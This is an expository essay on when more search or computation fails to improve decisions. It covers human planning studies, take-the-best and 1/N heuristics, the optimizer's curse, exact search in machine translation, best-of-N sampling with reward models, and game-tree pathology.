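In a game, a longer search should also produce better moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of tic-tac-toe played on a 4×9 board, in which the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many for a person to search.

One model of how people play a board game scores positions by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It explores the most promising continuations first and drops those with low scores. It also ignores some patterns at random, to mimic lapses of attention. Fitted to games among 40 people, it predicted 40.8% of the moves left out of the fitting. Comparisons with 22 alternatives showed that a model needed the scoring, the search and the lapses of attention to predict people's choices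 well. The model's search also helped to predict how long people thought and where they looked.

Van Opheusden and colleagues had thirty people play five sessions against computer opponents. The players' ratings rose by 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. The researchers attribute 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, while slightly worse scoring of positions lowered ratings by 7. These three changes do not add up to the full gain. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so they were looking further ahead in less time. Among 1,000 people who played on their phones, planning depth and attention improved similarly. Their scoring of positions improved too, perhaps because it had been worse to begin with.

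The fitted planning depth was four to six moves, more than players usually report. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that the later moves in such a plan are only loosely worked out, and that their model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* represents experts with a version of this model that has a depth of about five, and contrasts it with a shallower model for people who are new to a game.

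Another experiment gave thirty people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned more deeply when they had more time, as expected if a shortage of computation limits planning, but they did not play any better. The model suggests that they also overlooked more patterns at the longer limits, which canceled the benefit. For people, then, more time is not equivalent to more computing power, because their attention can lapse while they search.

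People also adjust their planning to some features of a task but not others. In *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making*, participants planned further ahead when they had more moves to make, and older adults planned about 0.3 steps less than younger ones. Neither group changed its planning depth when the results of certain moves became less predictable. A planner that saved effort wherever possible might have looked less far ahead in that case, because a surprise may force it to start again.

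### Simplifying the problem

People can also save effort by leaving things out of the problem before they search. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified version of a task a construal. In their experiments, people moved a dot through a maze, and a construal was the set of obstacles that a person took into account. Its value is

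VOR(c) = U(π) − |c|

where c is the construal, π is the best plan according to it, and |c| is the number of obstacles it includes. U(π) is the result of following that plan in the real maze, where each move costs 1.

Suppose a maze has seven obstacles and the shortest route takes 12 moves. A construal is the set of obstacles a person keeps in mind while planning, and its score drops by one for each move taken and each obstacle remembered. A construal with all seven obstacles finds the shortest route and scores −12 − 7 = −19. If two obstacles are enough to find the same route, remembering only those two scores −12 − 2 = −14. If the person leaves out one of the two, they run into it and take 16 moves, which scores −16 − 1 = −17. The best construal therefore has exactly two obstacles. If there were no penalty for remembering obstacles, the person could include all seven without lowering the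 score.

Ho and colleagues had 161 people solve twelve mazes and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings tended to be higher for obstacles the model included. Another 78 people solved mazes in which some important obstacles lay far from the best route, and then chose which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The model again predicted what they remembered.

Ho and colleagues used two control groups to test whether looking at the maze or moving through it could explain these memories. One group of 88 saw the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and another of 80 followed a trail of markers along a route someone else had planned. Their answers did not fully account for the planners' memories. The researchers also compared their model with ten other predictors, including the distance from the route and the by-products of ordinary search. In all nine measures,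 removing their model worsened the predictions the most or second most.

This does not explain how people find the right simplification. With seven obstacles there are 2⁷, or 128, possible construals, and the model makes a plan for each and tests it in the full maze. Planning once with all seven obstacles would take far less work. Ho and colleagues present the calculation as a standard to compare people with, not as a description of their thinking.

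*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to plan without deciding in advance which obstacles matter. The paper's simulated planner starts with only the goal, its own position and the walls that appear in every maze. It imagines a route and follows it one step at a time, checking the picture of the maze before each step. If an obstacle is in the way, the planner adds it to memory and finds a new route from there. It gradually forgets obstacles that are no longer relevant, and it never considers obstacles on routes it doesn't try.

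Chen and colleagues reanalyzed the maze experiments. Their just-in-time model predicted people's memories about as well as Ho and colleagues' model, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. In two other experiments, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them. The just-in-time model was much better than Ho and colleagues' model at predicting which obstacles people uncovered, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 compared with 0.65 and 0.74.

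In a new experiment, people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of bumpers. Some bumpers touched the ball but didn't change which of five bins it reached. Others made a large difference, but the ball hit them only about half the time. Ho and colleagues' model predicts better memory for bumpers that change the result, and the just-in-time model predicts better memory for those the ball is more likely to hit. People's memory correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at −0.65 with those of Ho and colleagues' model.

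The just-in-time shortcut mainly saves memory. In simulations on 40 random mazes, it gave the best overall result for most combinations of penalties on computation and memory use, but planning with every obstacle was better when the penalty was high for computation and low for memory. A person with more memory but no more processing speed might therefore do better without the shortcut. These results come from still pictures with a few objects in plain view, so people may simplify differently when the scene moves or they have to plan from memory.

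### Can mental costs explain anything?

All these models include a penalty for thinking, and a theorist who can choose the penalty freely can make any behavior look optimal. The theorist only has to give the observed strategy a penalty of zero and every other strategy a penalty greater than anything it could gain. Halpern and colleagues found the same flexibility in their models of agents that are penalized for computation. Resource-rational analysis is especially open to this objection because its last step lets the theorist revise the penalties when the predictions fail.

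The usual reply is that researchers can measure the costs or fix them in advance. Krueger and colleagues set the fee for each click, so their model had to predict how people would respond to a known fee. Ho and colleagues set the penalty for each obstacle equal to that of one move and preregistered their main predictions, although they fitted additional parameters in later analyses. Chen and colleagues fitted their model to one experiment with falling balls, then used the same settings in the experiment that distinguished it from a rival model. They also compared strategies over a wide range of costs, so their conclusion about efficiency doesn't depend on one convenient value.

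Krueger and colleagues also tested how much of the difference in points a hidden cost of clicking could explain. They raised the cost of a click in their model until it clicked as little as people did. This explained only 23.0% of the difference, and they note that even this figure assumes people respond optimally to the hidden cost. People may simply look at too little information. A single hidden cost cannot explain every mistake, so the theory can be proved wrong.

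The objection is stronger against attempts to explain the reflex that Huys and colleagues found. A theorist could say that looking past a large loss is unpleasant, and assume it is unpleasant enough to justify stopping in all three groups. For this to be an explanation, researchers would have to measure the unpleasantness separately, perhaps by finding out how much people would pay to avoid thinking about a loss, and show that it predicts who stops. Huys and colleagues did find that healthy volunteers with more symptoms of low mood were more likely to stop at large losses. This suggests that people differ in a way researchers could measure, but not that they differ in how unpleasant they find looking past a loss.

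## Simple rules that win without a shortage of compute

Mental effort may explain why people stop thinking early, but a computer can run both a simple rule and the fuller calculation to the end. If the rule still predicts better, a shortage of compute cannot explain why. This happens in two well-studied problems: judging which of two cities is larger, and dividing money among investments.

### Take-the-best and the German cities

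Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested rules for judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They used all 83 cities with more than 100,000 people, which make 3,403 pairs, and nine yes-or-no facts about each city, known as cues. The validity of a cue is

validity = correct answers the cue gives / pairs the cue can decide

If one city has a soccer team in the top league and the other doesn't, the city with the team is larger 87% of the time, so this cue has a validity of 0.87.

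A person using Gigerenzer and Goldstein's rule, take-the-best, checks the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one on which the cities differ, and picks the city that this cue favors. If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses. Someone who has heard of only one city picks it without checking any cues. The table shows how the rule applies to two invented cities.

| Cue | Validity | Share of pairs it can decide | City X | City Y |
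|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 2% | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | 25% | no | no |
| Top-league soccer team | 0.87 | 30% | yes | no |
| On the intercity rail line | 0.78 | 38% | no | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | 30% | no | yes |
| One-letter license plate code | 0.75 | 34% | no | no |
| University | 0.71 | 51% | no | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | 30% | no | no |
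| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | 27% | no | no |

Take-the-best passes over the first two cues, stops at the soccer team and picks X, without checking three other cues that favor Y. Tallying, which counts every cue equally, would pick Y by three cues to one. Adding up the validities would also favor Y, by 2.26 to 0.87.

The usual statistical method for such a problem is multiple regression. It weights the cues so that together they best fit the known populations, allowing for overlap between cues. With nine cues and 83 cities, this takes fewer than ten thousand multiplications, so any computer can finish it almost instantly.

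Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognized some of the cities and knew some of the facts about them. On average, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time and regression 65.7%. But the researchers had calculated the regression weights and the validities from the same cities they used for the test, so the near tie doesn't show how well either method predicts new cities.

Cross-validation is a better test, because researchers fit each method to some of the cases and test it on the rest. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that take-the-best was more accurate than multiple regression on new cities. When members of the research team asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse, and nobody expected it to win. It also won on average across 20 datasets,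 ten of them from a regression textbook, with tasks such as judging which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the known cases best but predicted new ones less accurately than either take-the-best or tallying. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression and tallying.

Doing more computation with the same data can make take-the-best less accurate on new cases. Ordinary take-the-best calculates the validity of each cue once. A more thorough version picks the best cue, recalculates the validity of the others using only the pairs that this cue leaves undecided, and repeats this down the list. The resulting order fits the known cases better, but on new cities it was less accurate than ordinary take-the-best and about as accurate as the more complex methods. Each recalculation uses fewer pairs than the one before, so chance has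 more influence on the order.

### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians explain such results by splitting a method's average squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

If we fit a method to many samples of the same size, its bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth. Its variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict from the available information.

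Suppose a café sells an average of 12 cakes a day, with a variance of 36. One manager always predicts 10. This prediction has no variance, but its bias of −2 adds 4 to the expected squared error. Another manager predicts the average of past sales, which has no bias but has a variance of 36 divided by the number of days recorded. The daily variation in sales adds 36 to the error of both predictions. With four days of records, the average has a variance of 9, so its total error is 45, compared with 40 for the fixed guess. With nine days the errors are equal, and with 36 days the average has the lower error, at 37.

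The second manager has calculated the average of the four numbers exactly, so a faster computer would give the same answer. Only more days of sales data would reduce the variance.

Gigerenzer and Brighton give a similar example in which the true pattern of temperatures over a year is a cubic curve, and each method is fitted to 30 noisy readings. A quadratic curve predicts better than a polynomial of degree 10, even though only the polynomial can match the true pattern, because the more flexible curve also fits the noise.

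### Dividing money equally

Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how to find the portfolio with the best trade-off between average return and risk. His method needs each asset's expected return, variance and covariance with every other asset, all of which investors have to estimate from past returns. Equal division, or the 1/N rule, puts the same amount into each of N assets. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Markowitz used this rule for his own retirement savings.

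DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimizing models on seven datasets. None of the models was consistently better than equal division. The datasets contained monthly returns on groups of assets: US sectors, US industries, national stock markets, three broad US portfolios, and three collections based on US stocks sorted by size and by book value relative to price.

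An earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), describes how each model's portfolio was calculated from the previous 120 months of returns, held for one month, then recalculated with the window moved forward a month. With 25 assets, the basic calculation takes fewer than 100,000 multiplications.

The researchers used three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation. The certainty-equivalent return is the guaranteed return that an investor would accept instead of the risky portfolio. Turnover is the share of the investor's wealth traded each month. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for equal division and Markowitz's basic method on three of the datasets.

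| Dataset | Equal division | Optimized with hindsight | Optimized from the past 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.188 | 0.385 | 0.079 |
| National stock markets | 0.128 | 0.209 | −0.072 |
| US stocks by size and value, with four market factors | 0.175 | 0.536 | −0.003 |

With hindsight, optimization would have achieved 1.6 to 3 times the Sharpe ratio of equal division, but it did worse on all three when it used estimates from past returns.

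Small errors in the estimates can lead to huge errors in the portfolio. For example, if two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99, the best portfolio puts half the money into each. But if the investor estimates the first return at 9%, the optimizer's portfolio has 635% of the money in the first asset and a short position of 535% in the second. This is the correct solution for those estimates, so running the optimizer for longer would not help.

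DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data optimization needs. If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns, Markowitz's method should beat equal division when

S*² − S₌² > N / M

where S* is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio, S₌ is that of equal division, N is the number of assets and M is the number of months of data. The left side reflects what equal division loses by ignoring real differences between assets, and corresponds to bias. The right side reflects what optimization loses through errors in its estimates, and corresponds to variance. Compute appears on neither side.

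With values based on the US stock market, S* is 0.15 and S₌ is 0.12. For 25 assets, M must be more than 25 / (0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months. This is close to the published estimate of about 3,000 months, or 250 years. For 50 assets, the published estimate is about 6,000 months, or 500 years. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months of data.

These estimates depend heavily on how much better the best portfolio is than the equal one. If S* is 0.40 and S₌ is 0.20, optimization needs about 210 months of data for 25 assets. In one of the draft's simulations, where the two ratios are almost equal, it needs 29,227 months, or more than 2,400 years. Optimization therefore does best with few assets, a long record and a large difference between the two portfolios. DeMiguel and colleagues offer equal division as a benchmark for other methods, not as investment advice.

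### What the simple rule assumes

Many psychologists explain heuristics as a trade-off in which people accept less accuracy to save effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that this is often wrong, because ignoring information can make judgments more accurate even if gathering information and computing take no effort. They call this a less-is-more effect. Whether it occurs depends on the environment, so they judge heuristics by their ecological rationality. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, use this term for how well a heuristic fits the patterns in its environment. They trace the idea to Simon, who explained methods such as satisficing by the environment as well as by the limits of the mind.

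The evidence supports the claim that a simple rule can beat a method that uses more information, but it doesn't show that ignoring the extra information is best. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that ignoring it is almost never best, and that the fuller method loses because it gives too much weight to a small sample.

The café illustrates their argument. A third manager believes, before seeing any sales, that the daily average is probably near 10, with a standard deviation of 2. Bayesian inference combines this belief with the records. With four days of sales, it gives the records a weight of 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31, and the guess of 10 the remaining 0.69. The resulting error, leaving out the noise, is 2.8, compared with 4 for the fixed guess and 9 for the plain average. A manager who was certain the average was 10 would give the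 records no weight, however many there were. The fixed guess is therefore Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior.

Parpart and colleagues prove the same kind of result for tallying. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimize

Σ (prediction error)² + θ Σ w²

The penalty θ pulls the weights toward zero, which is equivalent to a prior belief that they are small. Setting θ to zero gives ordinary regression. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the direction of each cue is known, such as that having a soccer team never suggests a smaller city. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink, but the ratios between them approach one. Only the ratios matter when comparing two options, so in the limit every cue counts equally.

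The proof for take-the-best uses a prior that suppresses information about the overlap between cues. In the limit, the model judges each cue by its own validity, as take-the-best does. The model also needs a decision rule that follows the single strongest cue. If the rule instead counts the cues on each side, the same prior leads to tallying. The proof therefore gives a better explanation of why take-the-best can ignore overlap than of why one cue should decide.

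Parpart and colleagues then varied the strength of the priors on the 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to show that heuristics succeed. Priors of intermediate strength predicted best on all 20, whatever the size of the training sample. This is strong evidence against the idea that discarding information is an advantage in itself. However, an agent would have to choose the strength of its prior without seeing the test cases, and the best strength depends on the environment.

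A heuristic can succeed because of an assumption it makes about the world. An agent with unlimited compute and the same assumption would lose nothing by calculating, because it could always reach the heuristic's answer and would depart from it only when the data justified doing so. For example, suppose an investor assumes that each asset's expected return is proportional to its covariance with the equally divided portfolio. With these expected returns, Markowitz's formula gives equal division.

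Unlimited compute is much less useful without a suitable assumption. If the café's true average were 20, the third manager's error with four days of records would be about 49, compared with 9 for the plain average, even though the manager calculated correctly. AIXI has the same problem when its universal prior is bad.

Whether a heuristic wins also depends on the calculation it is compared with. Take-the-best beats ordinary regression, but a regression with a suitable penalty takes little more computation and may beat take-the-best. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain can carry out the intermediate models. If it can't, people may use heuristics to approximate those models with less computation, and the compute-shortfall explanation would still apply.

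### Where the rules win and lose

Researchers disagreed for some years about how widely take-the-best succeeds. Nick Chater and colleagues tested it in 2003 against a neural network and other flexible methods on the city task. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the training sample contained up to 40% of the cities, but lost with larger samples. Brighton pointed out in 2006 that their test had included the training cities, which favored methods that fit known cases closely. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size.

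Take-the-best does not always win. Parpart and colleagues reanalyzed a dataset of house prices and found that it beat regression with 20 training cases but lost with 100. We would expect this if the heuristic's advantage comes from low variance, since more data reduce the variance of the regression.

Tallying can beat ordinary regression because, in a small sample, regression can mistakenly count a helpful cue against an option. Knowing the direction of each cue in advance prevents this error, and when Parpart and colleagues gave both methods that information, regression predicted better than tallying. Tallying did better when the methods had to learn the directions from the training cases.

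Early research on tallying found that it works well when the outcome is hard to predict, the cues are correlated and there are no more than ten cases per cue. The German cities data just meet the last condition, with 83 cities and nine cues. Take-the-best makes the same choices as a weighted sum if each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1, because later cues then can't outweigh an earlier one.

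Even this does not guarantee that take-the-best will predict best. Gigerenzer and Brighton created an artificial environment with weights of this kind and uncorrelated cues, where take-the-best has no bias, but the more thorough version, which recalculates validities, still predicted better. Ordinary take-the-best was more accurate in another environment, where the cues carried overlapping information. Variance accounted for nearly all the difference in both cases.

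Simple rules have also done well in business. Many retail managers treat customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for nine months. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a test in which this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model that used more of their purchase history.

*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the investment tests with returns up to 2023, subtracting trading costs of 0.5% of the amount traded. No strategy beat equal division on every dataset and measure, but more strategies beat it on some datasets than in the original tests. The paper attributes this to more volatile markets. Markowitz's method had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal division on the stocks sorted by size and value, with four market factors (0.42 against 0.19), but a lower one on US industries (0.06 against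 0.22).

A Bayesian model with a prior based on a theory of asset prices performed just as unevenly. It scored 0.34 against 0.22 for equal division on the industries, but −0.04 against 0.15 on the three broad US portfolios. An investor would have had to know in advance where the model's assumptions would hold.

Gelmini and Uberti also let the models use all the earlier returns instead of only the last 120 months. This reduced trading costs, but still no strategy won consistently. Their longest records covered 492 months (41 years), far fewer than the 3,000 that DeMiguel and colleagues had estimated were needed for 25 assets.

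## When more search leads to worse choices

Markowitz's method did badly with little data because it put the most money into assets whose returns it had overestimated. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate runs the same risk, because an estimate can be the highest partly by luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option turns out worse than estimated on average, even if the estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. A wider search includes more options that could be overestimated, so more compute can sometimes lead to a worse choice.

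### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Suppose several options each have a true value of 0, and the errors in their estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of three estimates is 0.85, the highest of ten is about 1.5, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2. The agent gets 0 whichever option it picks, so searching more widely only increases the gap between what it expects and what it gets.

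Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time.

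The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse makes the agent too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make its decision bad. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the agent knows nothing else about the options, it should still choose the one with the highest estimate.

The decision itself can get worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a company knows its old supplier is worth exactly 10. It also looks at new suppliers, each really worth 8, but its estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 2. It then picks the supplier with the highest estimate.

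| New suppliers considered | Chance of switching | Average estimate of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 10.17 | 9.68 |
| 10 | 82% | 11.17 | 8.36 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 13.02 | 8.00 |

A company that considered no new suppliers would do best. A faster computer would help if the errors come from rough calculation and the company has all the facts. If they come from never having visited the new suppliers' factories, the company needs to visit them.

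### Exact search in machine translation

Researchers got worse results from translation systems of the late 2010s when they completed the search for the most probable translation. In these systems, a neural network gave a probability to every possible next word. A translation's probability was the product of the probabilities of its words and of a marker that ended the sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 words, so programmers used beam search, often keeping about ten partial translations at a time.

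Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to finish the search. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so their program could safely discard any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one. They tested it by translating 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU, the quality score in the table, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

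| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next word | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation contained no words. This can happen even if the network gives every word of a good translation a high probability. If a translation has 20 words, counting the end marker, and each has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation consists only of the end marker, so it is more probable if the network gives that marker a probability of 0.001 at the start.

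A beam of 10 usually avoids this mistake because at least ten ordinary first words are more probable than the end marker, so the search drops the empty translation immediately. A wider beam is more likely to keep the empty translation, whose probability stays at 0.001 while the probabilities of other candidates fall with every added word. In an example from the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), quality peaked at a beam of 10, and wider beams produced translations that were too short.

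Stahlberg and Byrne also tried requiring every translation to have more than a quarter as many words as the original. Many translations were then only slightly longer than the minimum. They also tried fixing each translation's length to that of the beam search translation. On the roughly half of the sentences they tested this way, exact search and beam search had the same BLEU score, 37.0. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from the model's bias toward short translations.

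Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, describe beam search as an exact search for something other than the most probable text. For a beam of one, which always takes the most probable next word, the objective is

log P(y) − λ × Σ (uₜ − minimum uₜ)²

where y is the translation and uₜ is the surprisal of its word at step t, meaning minus the logarithm of that word's probability. The minimum is the surprisal of the most probable word at that step. As λ grows, the penalty forces the search to take the most probable word every time. Meister and colleagues prove a similar result for wider beams.

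In the example, the good translation has a log probability of −7.13 and the empty one −6.91. If the good translation uses the most probable word at every step, its penalty is zero. The end marker's surprisal is 6.91, compared with 0.36 for the most probable first word, so the empty translation's squared difference is about 42.9. Even with λ at 0.01, the empty translation's total falls to −7.34, below the good translation's −7.13.

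Meister and colleagues suggest that this penalty favors text that spreads information evenly, as people tend to do when they speak or write. In their experiments, translations with more even surprisal tended to have higher BLEU scores, and exact search with penalties for uneven surprisal did about as well as beam search. These results are better evidence than the theorem, which doesn't establish the claim on its own because one can describe almost any procedure as maximizing something.

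Lack of compute cannot explain why beam search did better here, because the exact search had finished. The network's probabilities were a poor measure of translation quality. The share of sentences whose most probable translation was empty fell to 25.8% with a larger, highly optimized network.

### Choosing the best of many outputs

Today's language models usually pick their words partly at random instead of searching for the most probable text. One common way to use more compute is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers, a scoring network called a reward model rates them, and the program outputs the highest-scoring one. With a perfect scorer, a larger N could only help. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, 100 answers have a 99.4% chance of including at least one right answer, which the scorer would rank highest.

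Real scorers make mistakes, and a larger N gives the program more chances to find an answer that the scorer overrates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on a small language model with up to 512 answers per question. They also tested a remedy in which a second network, trained on typical answers to grade-school math problems, predicts the scorer's internal response to each answer. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a penalty from the answer's score.

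| Test | Score only, best N | Score only, 512 answers | Score minus penalty, 512 answers | Penalty only, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder math (MATH-500) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the highest-scoring of 512 answers gave the right answer only 1.7% of the time, while ignoring the score and choosing the most typical answer gave the right one 22.1% of the time.

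Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

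n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

For example, suppose the scores of right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Then n* is e², or about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is instead 1.25, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. The formula is approximate, especially when n is small, but it shows that a modest change in the scorer's errors can greatly change how much search is useful.

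Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. They then used the scores to estimate n* and stopped after generating that many answers. With the reward model that showed this pattern most often, stopping early improved accuracy and saved compute in the cases where more answers lowered accuracy, but it did not improve accuracy in the other cases.

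*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a simplified model, that error starts to rise with more samples only if the scorer's ratings are far enough from the truth. But *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the scorer's errors limit what any method of choosing answers can guarantee, however many answers it examines. The limit also depends on how likely the language model is to produce good answers.

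More compute could still help with math problems if it went into checking answers instead of generating them. A math problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so a slower checker could detect a wrong answer that the scorer overrates. A scorer meant to predict which answer people will find most helpful may instead need more data about people.

### Deeper search in games

Chess programs generally play better when they search deeper, but this is not true of every game. Nau (1980) showed in *Pathology on Game Trees* that in an infinite class of game trees, searching deeper makes decisions more and more random.

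An artificial game shows how more search can lead to worse choices. Every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. Final positions are randomly and independently assigned as won or lost, with 61.8% won, which keeps the share of won positions the same at every earlier turn. The evaluation function misjudges 10% of positions at every stage of the game, and its errors are independent.

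A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. To recognize a lost position by looking one move ahead, minimax has to evaluate both resulting positions correctly, so it gets 19% of lost positions wrong. It gets only 7% of won positions wrong, but the overall error rate still rises from 10% to about 12%. The errors build up as minimax works back through the tree. Looking two moves ahead gives an error rate of 14%, four moves 19%, six moves 25% and eight moves 32%. The player would do better to evaluate each position without searching.

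Real games differ from this one in ways that usually make deeper search useful. A chess player who is a queen ahead is normally still ahead a move later, so the values of neighboring positions are related. The evaluation may also become more accurate near the end of the game, and some lines reach checkmate, where no estimate is needed. *On Game Graph Structure and Its Influence on Pathology* (Nau, 1983) shows that changing the structure of a class of games can remove the problem.

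Scores on a continuous scale also help, because most mistakes then occur between moves of nearly equal value. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) shows that a model with such scores and a suitable description of their errors no longer predicts that deeper search does harm. But the problem also occurs outside artificial games. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko studied programs that find routes across maps from commercial computer games, and found that looking further ahead did at least some harm in over 90% of their problems.

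In a finite game, a program has to rely on unreliable estimates only when it lacks the compute to search to the end. If the artificial game lasts 20 moves, it has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible endings. A computer can search them all in a moment and play perfectly, so a shallow search has no advantage over a complete one, as the compute-shortfall explanation predicts. But the shallow search's advantage over a deeper, incomplete search grows as the deeper one goes from two moves to eight, so a test that stopped at eight would wrongly count against that explanation.

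### Planning with an inaccurate model

A planner that learns how the world works from experience can have the opposite problem, with enough compute but too little data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied how far ahead such a planner should look. The planner multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. A common measure of its horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps if γ is 0.99 and two steps if γ is 0.5.

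Jiang and colleagues created 1,000 random problems, each with ten states and two actions, and judged every policy at γ = 0.99. The planner learned its model from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions, then calculated the exact best policy for that model. It did best on average when it used a γ of only about 0.4 to 0.65, a horizon of roughly two or three steps. The best horizon grew with the amount of data.

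This resembles the optimizer's curse, because a longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from. When γ is zero, only the immediate reward matters, so a single policy is best wherever the actions lead, provided the rewards are known and there are no ties. When γ is close to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best, depending on where the actions lead. A planner with little data can therefore choose a policy because of chance patterns in its model.

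Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on how much the planner can lose. A short horizon raises the bound because the planner gives too little weight to later rewards, and a long one raises it because errors in the model have more influence. For any given horizon, four times as much data halves the part due to model errors. The trade-off is like the one between bias and variance in statistics, and a faster computer would not change it, since the planner already calculates exactly.

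Another experiment in the same paper had a similar result for a different reason. The planner had an accurate model of a simulated rover that collects rock samples, but the problem was too large to solve exactly. It used Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated sequences per decision. An intermediate search depth gave the highest reward at all three settings, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. Here the planner could reduce its errors by running more simulations, so the short horizon did make up for limited compute.

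In both experiments, the planner did best with a shorter lookahead when its estimates were poor. One has to know where the errors come from to tell whether more compute would help. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a planner that learns how large its model's errors are around each state and looks further ahead where the errors are small.

### Discounting unreliable estimates

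Supporters of Bayesian decision theory can reply that none of these agents calculated expected utility correctly, because they treated uncertain estimates as if they were exact. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior beliefs, as the third café manager did with the sales records. If the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, with w = 1 / (1 + σ_e² / σ_v²)

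where σ_e is the standard deviation of the errors and σ_v is that of the true values.

Suppose the new suppliers in the earlier example differ in value, and the company knows that they are worth 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 2, so w is 0.2, and an estimate of 13 becomes 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 8 = 9. The company stays with its old supplier, which is worth 10, and would switch only if a new supplier's estimate were above 18.

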